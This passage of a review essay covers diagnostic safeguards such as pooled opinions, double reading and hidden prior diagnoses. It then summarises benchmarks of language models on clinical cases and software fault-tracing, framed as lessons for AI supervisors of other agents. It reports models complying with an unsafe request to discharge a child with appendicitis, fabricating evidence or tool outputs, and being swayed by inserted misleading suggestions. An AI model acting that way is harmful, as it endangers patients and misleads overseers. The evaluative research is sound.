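Five of the seven studies that Tung and Melchiorre rated as good were successful, compared with one of the four they rated as poor, so poor methods do not seem to explain the successes. The larger limitation is that only 30 of the 1,530 participants were attending physicians, the senior doctors responsible for patients, and no study examined diagnostic decisions in a real clinic. None of the studies followed participants over the long term.

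### Pooling independent diagnoses

Another approach is to have several people diagnose the same case separately and combine their answers. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, used 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and students write cases and solve each other's. Each user submits a ranked list of diagnoses. The researchers combined these into a group list by giving each user's first diagnosis one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point and so on, then adding up the points for each diagnosis.

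Suppose one doctor lists a clot in the lungs, pneumonia and heart failure, in that order. A second lists heart failure and then a clot, and a third lists pneumonia and then a clot. The scores are

$$\text{clot: } 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 2, \qquad \text{pneumonia: } \tfrac12 + 1 = 1.5, \qquad \text{heart failure: } \tfrac13 + 1 \approx 1.33.$$

The clot comes first, although only one doctor thought it the most likely diagnosis.

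Barnett and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top three. Individuals were correct in 62.5% of cases, groups of two in about 75%, groups of five in about 80% and groups of nine in 85.6%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from adding a second person. Groups of nine still did better than individuals by almost 20 percentage points even when each person and each group could give only one diagnosis.

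Pooling diagnoses works because people who are wrong tend to be wrong in different ways, while those who are right agree. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses* describes a 2016 study in which Ralf Kurvers and colleagues combined more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors. But groups outperformed their best member only when the members were about equally accurate.

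If three doctors each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is correct 90% of the time. If one doctor is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right only 79% of the time, so asking the best doctor alone would be better. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reports the same pattern for images of the spine, and recommends combining readings when nobody knows how accurate each reader is.

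In Barnett and colleagues' study, pairs of non-specialists solved 77.7% of the cases in a specialty, while individual specialists in that field solved 66.3%. Similar ability may also explain this surprising result. The specialists did only slightly better than other individuals, who solved 63.9%, so the pairs lacked little expertise on these cases. The gap between cardiologists and non-specialists might be larger with real heart patients.

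The teaching cases also came with the important facts already selected, whereas a doctor with a real patient must decide what to ask and which tests to order. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) came somewhat closer to practice. It used diagnoses that 260 general practitioners made from nine written cases and that 30 general practitioners made after seeing 12 actors playing patients. Groups that gave every doctor an equal vote were substantially more accurate than the average individual doctor, and larger groups did better. As in the other pooling studies, however, a computer assembled the groups afterwards, so the results don't show how well the method would work in a busy clinic.

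Doctors use different words for the same disease, which makes their diagnoses harder to combine. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* uses software to convert each diagnosis to a standard medical code before adding up the scores.

### Two readers for each mammogram

Second opinions have become routine in breast screening. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that the European standard is two readers, with a third to settle disagreements, whereas one reader is the norm in the United States.

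*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports what a second reader added in 99,013 consecutive screenings. The first reader recalled 2,928 women for further tests, which found 616 cancers. The second reader, who did not know the first reader's decisions, recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers. This increased the number of cancers found by 13% and added 530 false alarms. About 13% of the women recalled only by the second reader had cancer, compared with 21% of those recalled by the first.

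Much of this cost comes from recalling every woman whom either reader is worried about. Arbitration by a third person reduces recalls and misses few additional cancers. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (2015), Wolf, Krause and colleagues tested voting rules that combine several radiologists' judgements. These rules caught more cancers than single radiologists did and raised fewer false alarms.

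### When the second reader knows the first answer

The benefit of a second reader depends on how independent their judgement is of the first reader's. For example, two readers might each miss 20% of cancers in a programme that recalls a woman if either is worried. The programme will miss 4% of cancers if their misses are independent, but 12% if the second reader adopts the first reader's verdict half the time and judges independently otherwise.

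Seeing the first verdict can make a second opinion worse, but hiding it does not make the two readers fully independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* found that specialist second opinions made diagnoses of skin lesions more reliable, but that no strategy greatly reduced disagreement over early melanomas.

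In *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*, Elmore and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial to test whether an earlier diagnosis influences specialists who diagnose skin disease from biopsies. Healio (2022) reports that 149 of these specialists first examined biopsies from 90 patients without seeing any earlier diagnosis. More than a year later, they received the same images with a diagnosis from another experienced specialist, and their own diagnoses shifted towards it.

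According to Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022), the effect was similar in specialists who had said earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all. It also drew them away from correct diagnoses. Most of them still preferred to see an earlier diagnosis when giving a second opinion. Elmore and colleagues recommend withholding it if the purpose is to get an independent view.

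A specialist can reasonably move towards a competent colleague's opinion, since that opinion is evidence. But a hospital is wrong to treat the two opinions as separate confirmations. The second already contains part of the first, so counting both in full is the same mistake as counting a log and its summary as two findings. Even if seeing the earlier diagnosis made each second opinion more accurate on average, the two opinions together could still carry less information than two formed independently.

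The same influence appears in routine screening. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) analysed the mammograms of 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres. At some centres, the second reader could not see the first reader's decision. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader saw no problem, seeing that decision made no difference to how often the second reader agreed.

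These extra agreements matter because they can bypass arbitration, which is meant to catch unnecessary recalls. Centres that hid the decision recalled fewer women, and a slightly higher share of those recalled had cancer (22.1%, compared with 20.6%). The number of cancers detected did not clearly differ. The study does not show that hiding the decision caused the lower recall rate. First readers at those centres also recalled fewer women, even though first readers at all centres had no earlier decision to see, so the centres must have differed in other ways.

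Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study of a programme without arbitration, meaning that no third person reviewed disagreements between the two readers. The readers found 83% of cancers when the second did not know the first's decision and 76% when the second reader did. The independent readers also sent more women without cancer for biopsies. Independence may therefore matter more when there is no arbitration.

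Radiologists call relying too much on a previous report *satisfaction of report*. Onder, Yarasir and colleagues (2021), in *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples*, describe a man who had regular neck scans after cancer of the larynx. The scans also showed the tops of his lungs, where each report noted the same scarring. Radiologists trusted those reports and repeatedly overlooked a nodule of lung cancer growing within the scars until it was large. The series of scans documents a case of diagnostic momentum.

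Ignoring the patient's history would also have been a mistake, because comparing the new scan with earlier ones would have revealed the growth. Onder and colleagues list failure to make this comparison as a separate type of error. A sensible compromise is for radiologists to record what they see on the new scan, then compare it with the old images, and read the old reports last.

### AI support in Swedish screening

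In a Swedish trial, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

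| | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The trial mainly tested whether AI support would increase *interval cancers*, which are found between screenings and include tumours that the readers missed. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI support, and the data were compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. AI support therefore met the standard, but the trial does not show that it reduces interval cancers.

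In the two years after screening, 82 interval cancers appeared with AI support and 93 without it. Combined with the detection rates, these figures imply that screening found roughly 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it. Screening with AI support therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Later screening would probably have found some of the rest, and finding them earlier might have helped. Others might never have caused harm. The results do not include deaths from breast cancer, so it is unclear how many women benefited.

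The trial also tested the whole system at once, so its results don't show how much of the effect came from the AI's marks on the images and how much from sending the riskier mammograms to two readers. Since the radiologists saw the marks, the AI was not an independent second reader, and they could have missed a tumour because the AI had left it unmarked. The overall result suggests that any such harm was smaller than the benefit of the AI marking tumours that people would have overlooked.

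### Feedback and confidence

A doctor who sends a patient home may never hear that another hospital changed the diagnosis. This makes it hard to become well *calibrated*, which means, for example, being correct about 80% of the time when 80% confident. Prakash and colleagues' review found that immediate feedback appeared to improve accuracy, but the studies it covered were too flawed to measure by how much.

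A doctor's confidence is somewhat informative, but it is a poor guide to when they need help. In Kämmer and colleagues' experiment, students' confidence averaged 72 out of 100 when they were correct and 57 when they were wrong. However, Kuhn and colleagues cite research showing that doctors judge the difficulty of a case badly, and in Lambe and colleagues' 2018 trial, confidence barely changed during reflection. In Blanchard and colleagues' study, choosing the diagnosis of the most confident doctor in a group brought only a marginal improvement, so an equal vote was the better rule. A hospital that asks for second opinions only when the first doctor feels unsure will probably miss many of the cases that need one.

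### Ranking the safeguards

The table ranks the safeguards by how strong the evidence is that they help. Results from patients count for more than results from written cases.

| Safeguard | Written cases and stored images | Real patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI support for people reading mammograms | Not needed for the ranking | Large randomised trial: more cancers detected, no more false alarms, effect on deaths unknown |
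| 2. A second reader | Voting among radiologists improves accuracy | More cancers detected, but more false alarms without arbitration |
| 3. Hiding the first diagnosis from the second reader | Randomised trial: an earlier diagnosis misleads specialists | Observational studies: fewer recalls in England, more cancers detected in the Netherlands |
| 4. Pooling several independent diagnoses | Large gains in very large samples | Little or no evidence |
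| 5. Deliberate reflection and similar tools | Small average gain, none for students in the 2018 trial | Little or no evidence |
| 6. A list of candidate diseases | Large gain if the list contains the answer, possible harm if not | Little or no evidence |
| 7. Feedback on outcomes | Promising, but nobody has measured the effect reliably | Little or no evidence |
| 8. Bias training and general debiasing checklists | Mixed results for training, no benefit from SLOW | Little or no evidence |

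Whether reflection or disease lists should rank higher is debatable. Lists produced a much bigger improvement in Kämmer and colleagues' experiment, but reflection has been tested in more trials. A hospital with a good list for a common symptom could reasonably try the list first.

The top three safeguards also rank highly partly because of the task. A mammogram reader answers a narrow question about one disease, using an image that a second person can examine just as well, and the people running the screening programme usually learn the answer within a few years. A doctor seeing a breathless patient has dozens of possible explanations to consider and must decide which evidence to collect. Pooling independent opinions has had the best results so far for this more open-ended kind of diagnosis, but those results come from written cases, actors and computer-simulated groups.

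## Tests of AI models on medical cases

Language models now answer more than 90% of US medical licensing-style questions correctly, but these questions supply all the relevant facts, so the scores don't show whether a model would have asked for them. Newer tests make the model request each finding, or decide whether it has seen enough to answer. These tests are closer to the work of an AI supervisor, which has to choose which files to open and when to stop.

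AI models can be much less accurate when they have to gather the information for a diagnosis themselves. Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025), in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave six models a version of a medical student's oral exam. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, diagnosed 69% of cases correctly when it received the full record, but 35% when it had to question the patient and order the tests itself.

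### Requesting evidence in three rounds

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on OncoRounds, a set of 20 difficult cases, nearly all of them blood cancers. A haematologist wrote the cases from scratch so that they would not be in the models' training data.

Each case has three rounds. The first takes place in an outpatient clinic, with blood counts and other quick tests. The second adds scans and biopsies on a hospital ward, and the third adds genetic results and the patient's detailed treatment history. In every round, the model requests one item at a time until it commits to a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan. Five copies of GPT-5 Mini then compare its answers with the reference and vote on the marks. Their marks agreed well with the haematologist's.

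| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of the available data obtained | 56.8% | 56.7% | 25.7% |
| Diagnosis correct | 48.7% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Diagnosis partly correct | 34.3% | 48.7% | 46.8% |
| Diagnosis wrong | 17.0% | 6.7% | 11.6% |

The overall score averages the marks for diagnosis, alternatives and treatment. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 68.1%, and Llama 3.3 70B lowest, with 40.2%. Every model did worst on the list of alternatives.

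Models that obtained more of the available data scored higher overall. The correlation was 0.69, so differences in data obtained could account for about half of the variation in scores between models. But a more capable model may both know more medicine and ask for more data, so the correlation doesn't show that extra requests would have raised a given model's score. Models that made more requests also didn't always score higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.3 requests per round and came fourth, while GLM 4.7 averaged 5.6 and came 25th.

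It is unclear why requests dropped so sharply in the last round. Braitsch and colleagues offer two possible explanations, the length of the transcript by then and the models' training on cases that arrive complete. The design of the test may also have contributed. About 41% of all requests returned no data, often because the item was invalid or not yet available in that round, and the benchmark ended a case after too many wrong requests. Models with several failed requests in their transcripts may therefore have made fewer new ones.

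### Did the models anchor?

In 323 of the 630 completed runs, the first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right. In 212 of those (65.6%), the model still had not reached a fully correct diagnosis by the third round. Braitsch and colleagues call this "pronounced diagnostic anchoring".

The figure is weaker evidence of anchoring than it appears, because it counts partly right diagnoses as wrong. A model that moved from a completely wrong answer to a nearly complete one was not counted as having recovered. The share of completely wrong diagnoses fell between the first round and the third. The paper also describes errors as lasting at nearly twice the rate of correct diagnoses, but correct diagnoses lasted in 49.2% of runs, which makes the ratio about 1.3.

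The reference answer also became more demanding. In one case, the correct diagnosis in the first round was myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder. By the third round, it was acute myeloid leukaemia, with the subtype, chromosome changes and risk category. Of the 29 models that were right at first, 26 did not get full marks at the end. Typically, they had switched to leukaemia, as the evidence required, but left out some of the detail, so they had not anchored on the earlier diagnosis.

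Braitsch and colleagues recognise this pattern and suggest that the models anchored on an initial level of detail rather than on a disease. A simpler explanation for many of these cases is that the models never requested the results that contained the detail, which would be a failure to search, not anchoring.

Some models corrected nearly all their early errors. In the table, an early error includes a partly correct diagnosis.

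| | Early errors corrected by round 3 | Correct early diagnoses lost by round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 12 |
| Grok 4 | 6 of 9 | 3 of 11 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 4 of 8 | 2 of 11 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 1 of 14 | 5 of 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 9 | 6 of 10 |

The numbers for each model are small, but the gap between 13 of 14 for the two Opus models and 1 of 23 for the bottom two is unlikely to be due to chance. Model age doesn't explain the gap, since Gemini 3.1 Pro is the newest of the six. Claude Opus 4.5 made the most requests, twice as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Braitsch and colleagues suggest that the failures reflect "a structural property" of how language models handle incomplete information. The large differences between models are evidence against that, at least for the failure to correct early mistakes.

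### The comparison with novice doctors

Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the models showed "the same cognitive biases that characterize novice clinicians". To look for biases, they had Claude Opus 4.6 read the reasoning of the 17 models whose full reasoning is visible and label the errors using a list based on Croskerry's work. The most common labels were search satisficing, premature closure and anchoring.

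Opus 4.6 found an error of any kind in only 89 of 1,008 evaluations (8.8%), although 58% of all final diagnoses did not receive full marks. Part of the gap comes from the labelling rules, which excluded incomplete work-ups because the benchmark measured those separately. A model that stopped asking questions but made no visible reasoning error would have received no label. The study therefore gives good evidence that models gather too little information, but much weaker evidence that they reason like biased novices.

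No doctors took the test, so the comparison relies on earlier descriptions of how novices fail. Zwaan and colleagues found that trained physicians inconsistently apply the labels on which those descriptions depend. Opus 4.6, which scored the models' reasoning, was also one of the models tested. It gave Claude models three of the four highest scores, although the researchers checked a random sample of 50 of its assessments.

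The paper's abstract describes the reasoning scores as "decorrelated from accuracy", but its results report a correlation of 0.56 across the 17 models, so models with better reasoning tended to be more accurate. The abstract may mean that 91% of the evaluations passed a threshold for high-quality reasoning even though average accuracy across all the models was only 56%. A model can reason well from the evidence it has and still be wrong because it never requested the decisive test. An operator who reads a supervisor's well-argued explanation should therefore also check which files the supervisor opened.

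### What happens when a model has to wait

In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would do better if they saw more evidence before answering. They split 1,050 published case reports into single findings, about 26 per case, and revealed them one at a time. After each finding, the model could wait without penalty or choose one of ten diagnoses, which ended the case.

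Three other AI models marked the point where the evidence first ruled out all but the correct diagnosis, and the researchers kept only cases where all three agreed. An answer before that point counted as premature, even if it was right.

All nine models tested, which were open models from Chinese developers, often failed to answer at the right time. The smallest, Qwen3-8B, answered too early in 99% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the lowest rate, at 25%. The larger and newer models often made the opposite mistake, waiting after they had enough evidence or never answering.

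Feng and colleagues then took the cases in which a model had answered too early and made it wait until the marked point. Accuracy in those cases rose by between 30 and 48 percentage points, depending on the model. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation would be that stopping early causes errors. Making a model wait isn't a usable safeguard, though, because nobody knows in advance where that point lies in a new case.

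Reasoning before each decision made the models more likely to answer too early. With reasoning mode on, seven models did so in 94% to 99.7% of cases. Qwen3.8-27B's rate of early answers rose from 37% to 94%, and its accuracy fell from 73% to 37%. Perhaps a model that reasons at length about a few findings tends to build a convincing case for one diagnosis. An operator can't assume that a supervisor with more time to reason will wait for more evidence.

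*Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) found a similar pattern in psychiatry, where premature diagnoses were less accurate than timely ones. Prompts that encouraged models to wait before diagnosing helped only a little.

### Questions with no right answer

*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) defines premature closure as a model committing to an answer when it should ask, abstain, refuse or send the patient to urgent care. The researchers tested five models in three ways.

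The first test used 500 questions from MedQA, a set based on US licensing exams, with the correct option deleted from half of them. Models were prompted to answer as a careful clinician and were allowed to abstain, but they still chose a wrong option in 55% to 81% of the altered questions. Results were almost the same (53% to 82%) on questions from African medical schools.

The second test used 861 realistic health conversations from the HealthBench benchmark, and the third used 191 requests that physicians had written to provoke unsafe answers. In one of these requests, a five-year-old has clear signs of appendicitis, and the user asks for notes discharging the child with antibiotics.

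Handler and colleagues repeated each test with a safety prompt. For the exam questions, they told the model to abstain unless it was highly confident, adding that "it is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess". For the other two tests, they told it to recommend immediate care in a possible emergency and to express uncertainty instead of speculating. The table gives the rate of premature closure with and without the safety prompt.

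| | Exam questions without a correct option (MedQA) | Health conversations | Requests written to provoke unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

The safety prompt helped every model on every test. Accuracy on the unaltered exam questions fell by only about one percentage point, except for Grok 3, which became noticeably less accurate. The prompt also didn't make the models more hesitant in conversations that already contained enough information. But much of the problem remained, and every model still failed on more than half of the provocative requests.

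In the health conversations, the models responded to signs of danger much more reliably than to missing information. When a question lacked important details but sounded harmless, they answered without asking for them in 73% to 96% of cases. When details were missing but there were signs of an emergency, they failed to urge care in 5% to 36% of cases. The original prompt's request for "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response" may have encouraged the models to answer without asking for more details.

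The three tests probably measure more than one weakness. Claude Opus 4.7 had the worst result on the exam questions and the best on the provocative requests. An exam question with its correct answer deleted still contains all the clinical evidence, so choosing a wrong option resembles trusting an incomplete list of explanations more than ending a search early. In the appendicitis example, some models correctly named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis but still followed the unsafe instruction to write the discharge notes.

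### Misplaced confidence and the habit of answering

A model that answers too soon may be sure of a wrong answer, or it may be unsure and answer anyway. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets of Miscalibration* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a position paper without new experiments, distinguishes these two failures. It calls misplaced confidence in a claim *semantic miscalibration*, and misjudging whether to answer, ask or abstain *metacognitive miscalibration*. A model can answer despite low confidence because its training has favoured responding.

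Ordinary scoring can create that habit. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing. A model that is 10% sure should then answer, because it has nothing to lose. If a wrong answer instead costs $k$ points, a model whose answer has probability $p$ of being correct should respond only when

$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

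With a penalty of three points, it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

Acting on low confidence and being overconfident require different remedies. If a supervisor acts on a cause despite reporting only 55% confidence in it, the operator can add a rule that blocks action below, say, 80%. That rule would not stop a supervisor that reports 95% confidence in the wrong cause. That supervisor needs better-calibrated confidence, or a requirement to run further checks however confident it is.

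To tell the two apart, Hu and colleagues recommend giving a model pairs of cases, one with enough information and one without, and recording both its confidence and its decision. Handler and colleagues asked for a confidence score with each exam answer but did not report the scores. However, when they used a safety prompt instructing models to abstain unless highly confident, the average rate of wrong choices on MedQA fell from about 70% to 48%. Some of the original answers were therefore probably guesses that the models could recognise as such. The remaining wrong choices could reflect misplaced confidence or a failure to follow the instruction.

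Feng and colleagues measured confidence separately, using the probability that a model assigned to each of the ten diagnoses. They compared it with accuracy using the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the two. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B was right in 11% of the cases it answered and had a calibration error of 90 percentage points. Its confidence was misplaced, since it must have been almost certain nearly every time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right in 28.5% of the cases it answered and had an error of 40 points, so its average confidence can't have been much above 68%. Yet it answered too early in 97% of cases, although waiting carried no penalty. That looks more like a habit of answering, combined with some overconfidence.

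The probabilities a model gives after reasoning may largely reflect the conclusion it has just written, so a supervisor's confidence is probably more informative if the operator records it before the supervisor argues for a cause.

Chiu and colleagues found that models usually became more confident in the diagnoses they kept, correct or not, as a case went on. They see this as a form of confirmation bias, but a perfect Bayesian would tend to show the same pattern, because it would drop diagnoses that new evidence had made less probable and keep those it had made more probable. A better test for this bias is whether confidence in a wrong diagnosis rises after a finding that counts against it.

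### Planting a misleading suggestion

Experimenters can also add a biasing statement to a case, much as Al Essa and colleagues added a distracting detail for their students. In 2024, Schmidgall and colleagues added such statements to medical exam questions to create BiasMedQA, which they used to test models that are now long out of date. According to Braitsch and colleagues, the statements made the models less accurate, and some model families were less affected than others.

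Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, ran a similar test on a team of agents. The agents played a patient, a doctor, a specialist and a source of test results. The researchers looked for the turn at which the doctor agent's diagnosis shifted most and inserted a suggestion just before it. For each of nine biases, including anchoring and premature closure, they inserted a wrong suggestion supported by reasoning that reflected the bias.

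The effects were small. The doctor agent was right in 50% of cases without a suggestion and in 44% to 52% with one. Each condition had 50 cases, so the largest fall was three cases. These tests measure how easily a wrong suggestion sways the agent, but don't show that it would anchor or stop early without one.

According to the abstract, wrong or biased suggestions lowered accuracy by up to 6%, but the effect was much larger in a smaller comparison in the same paper. In 25 cases, a wrong suggestion during the conversation with the patient cut accuracy from 60% to 32%. In another set of cases, wrong suggestions seemed to raise accuracy from 19% to 44%. The paper reports 25 cases in that set too, but no whole number of correct diagnoses out of 25 gives 19%. The samples are too small and the results too inconsistent to establish the size of the effect. Every agent ran on GPT-4.1, which was an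 old model by the time the study appeared.

In the same paper, correct suggestions improved accuracy overall, but they also made the doctor agent more likely to finish early, sometimes without consulting the specialist. This is still worth following up because a helpful hint in a ticket could likewise lead a supervisor to skip the check that would reveal a second fault.

Feng and colleagues' larger experiment gives clearer results. In 318 cases, they inserted a finding that pointed either weakly or strongly to a wrong diagnosis. The strong version lowered final accuracy by up to 27 percentage points more than the weak one. Some of that drop could reflect sound reasoning, as Norman argued about the student experiment.

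Two other tests gave results that are harder to defend as good reasoning. One added either a repeat of an earlier finding or irrelevant text to the same case. Neither contains new evidence, so the model's next response should have been the same, but it differed in 5.5% to 34% of comparisons. The other test shuffled the findings that came before the point of sufficient evidence, which changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of cases. Early stopping explains part of this. But outcomes also often differed when the model had seen the same evidence in both orders before stopping, even though its probabilities for the ten diagnoses were nearly identical by then.

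### More recent models

Most of these studies used models that newer ones have since surpassed. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 333 cases written by clinicians. The model questions a simulated patient, looks up records and orders tests, usually within 32 turns. To pass, it must reach the correct diagnosis, ask about every topic on the clinician's list, and complete every required step, such as a particular test or referral, within any limits the clinician sets.

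| | Correct diagnosis | Every required step completed | Share of required topics raised | Passed on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 44.1% | 89.9% | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.7% | 49.8% | 84.4% | 28.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 39.3% | 88.0% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.8% | 53.8% | 76.5% | 18.9% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 66.4% | 12.9% | 79.5% | 3.9% |

The newer models diagnose much better than GPT-4o but still skip steps that clinicians consider necessary. The limit on turns doesn't seem to be the main reason. When Fang and colleagues removed it for three models on 50 of the cases, the pass rate rose by only four to eight percentage points.

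Skipping a step didn't usually lead to a wrong diagnosis. Claude Opus 5 must have reached the correct diagnosis in at least 47% of all cases despite missing a required step. The newly qualified doctors in Prakash and colleagues' simulated emergencies did much the same. Some of the skipped steps may matter for treatment or safety rather than diagnosis, and others only in the rare case where the obvious diagnosis is wrong.

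Having to ask for information now affects models very differently. GPT-5.4 did 13 percentage points better when it could question the patient and order tests than when it received a written summary, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did 35 points worse. The summary contained the patient's history but apparently no new test results, so the comparison differs from the one in Chiu and colleagues' oral exam. Even so, it shows that gathering evidence is no longer a weakness of every model.

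An operator who scores a supervisor only on whether it names the right fault could easily miss that it skips checks. To catch this, the operator could include faults in the test that only a particular check can distinguish from a common fault.

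## AI models tracing faults in software and in other agents

A large website runs as dozens of small programs, called services, that depend on one another. When one breaks, the services that rely on it fail too, and the most prominent alert may come from a service with no fault of its own. Engineers must trace the symptoms back to the original fault, much as a supervisor does when a worker goes wrong. Researchers can break a copy of such a system on purpose so that they know the right diagnosis, which reviewers of patient records seldom know for certain.

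### 48,000 simulated failures

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested six open language models on 300 faults from two demonstration systems, MicroSS (24 components) and Online Boutique (an imitation web shop with 60 components). In each case, experimenters had deliberately caused a single fault, such as a missing file or an overloaded processor.

The models received a map of how the components connect and a list of alerts from logs, measurements such as memory use, and records of calls between services. They had to give three ranked hypotheses, each naming the faulty component, the type of fault and the route by which it had spread.

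Riddell and colleagues compared three workflows. In the simplest, the model read everything and answered in a single pass. In ReAct, it alternated between reasoning and using tools to inspect components. In Plan-and-Execute, it wrote a plan, followed it with the same tools and revised it as results came in. They also varied the format of the alerts and the map, and removed each source of alerts in turn, for a total of 48,000 runs and 228 days of computing time.

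The table shows how often the best model, Qwen 3 32B, got both the component and the type of fault right in its first hypothesis.

| | MicroSS | Online Boutique |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 31% | 1.9% |
| ReAct | 29% | 3.5% |
| Plan-and-Execute | 24% | 2.4% |
| Random guessing | 2% | 0.1% |

The model did far better than chance, but its answers were much too unreliable to act on. Being able to investigate hardly helped it and made some smaller models perform worse. Under Plan-and-Execute, 87% of Qwen 3 4B's runs had errors such as exceeding the step limit.

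Removing the records of calls between services often made the models more accurate, by up to seven percentage points. Riddell and colleagues noticed that models concentrated on these numerous records and overlooked other connections, such as which machine a service ran on. The call records resembled the salient distracting findings in the medical experiments. Extra evidence can mislead a perfect Bayesian in a single case, but it should not reduce their average accuracy over many cases. Norman's defence of the medical students, that true information can mislead a good reasoner, therefore does not work well here.

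### Sixteen reasoning failures

To find where the reasoning went wrong, Riddell and colleagues read 30 of the models' outputs and drafted a list of failures. They revised the list over seven rounds, each with 20 more outputs that a person and GPT-5 labelled in parallel. The final list has 16 entries.

| Group | Failure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| General | Fabricated evidence | Cites an alert or record that does not exist |
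| | Temporal misordering | Places a cause after its effect |
| | Spurious causal attribution | Claims a causal link that nothing supports |
| | Evidential insufficiency | Relies on evidence too weak for the claim |
| | Anchoring bias | Settles early on one hypothesis and neglects others |
| | Invalid inference | Commits a logical fallacy |
| | Internal contradiction | Makes two incompatible statements |
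| Specific to fault-finding | Metric interpretation error | Misreads a measurement, such as taking falling memory use for a leak |
| | Confused provenance | Blames the component that reported the symptom |
| | Unjustified specificity | Blames one copy of a service when the evidence fits every copy |
| | Arbitrary evidence selection | Follows some alerts and ignores earlier or stronger ones |
| Procedural | Failure to update | Keeps a claim that later evidence contradicts |
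| | Simulation or role confusion | Makes up a tool's output and treats it as real |
| | Excessive speculation | Theorises at length instead of checking |
| | Repetition | Goes over the same plan without making progress |
| | Arithmetic error | Miscalculates a figure |

GPT-5 then labelled 3,073 runs and found about five failures in each, close to the five or six biases per case that Croskerry and Campbell found in emergency medicine. Croskerry and Campbell studied only failed diagnoses. Riddell and colleagues included correct runs too, so they could check which failures were more common when the answer was wrong.

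### Which failures went with wrong answers

They used the *risk difference*, $p_1 - p_0$, and the *relative risk*, $p_1 / p_0$, where $p_1$ is the share of correct answers among runs with a given failure and $p_0$ is the share among runs without it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that GPT-5 finds anchoring in 100 of 400 runs. Twelve of those 100 runs reach the right answer, compared with 90 of the other 300. Then

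$$\text{risk difference} = 0.12 - 0.30 = -0.18, \qquad \text{relative risk} = \frac{0.12}{0.30} = 0.40.$$

Runs with anchoring are therefore correct 18 percentage points less often than the others, or 40% as often. Both measures are useful because a fall from 4% to 1% is a risk difference of only 3 percentage points but a relative risk of 0.25.

In the real data, four failures (anchoring, repetition, arbitrary evidence selection and failure to update) were each associated with a drop of more than 15 percentage points in correct answers, with a risk difference below −0.15 and a relative risk below 0.55.

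Oddly, runs labeled with confused provenance or evidential insufficiency were more often correct than runs without those labels. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to the requirement to give three hypotheses. A model that was already confident in its first answer had to find two more, often with poor support. The run then counted as correct because of its good hypothesis but still received one of these labels because of the weak ones.

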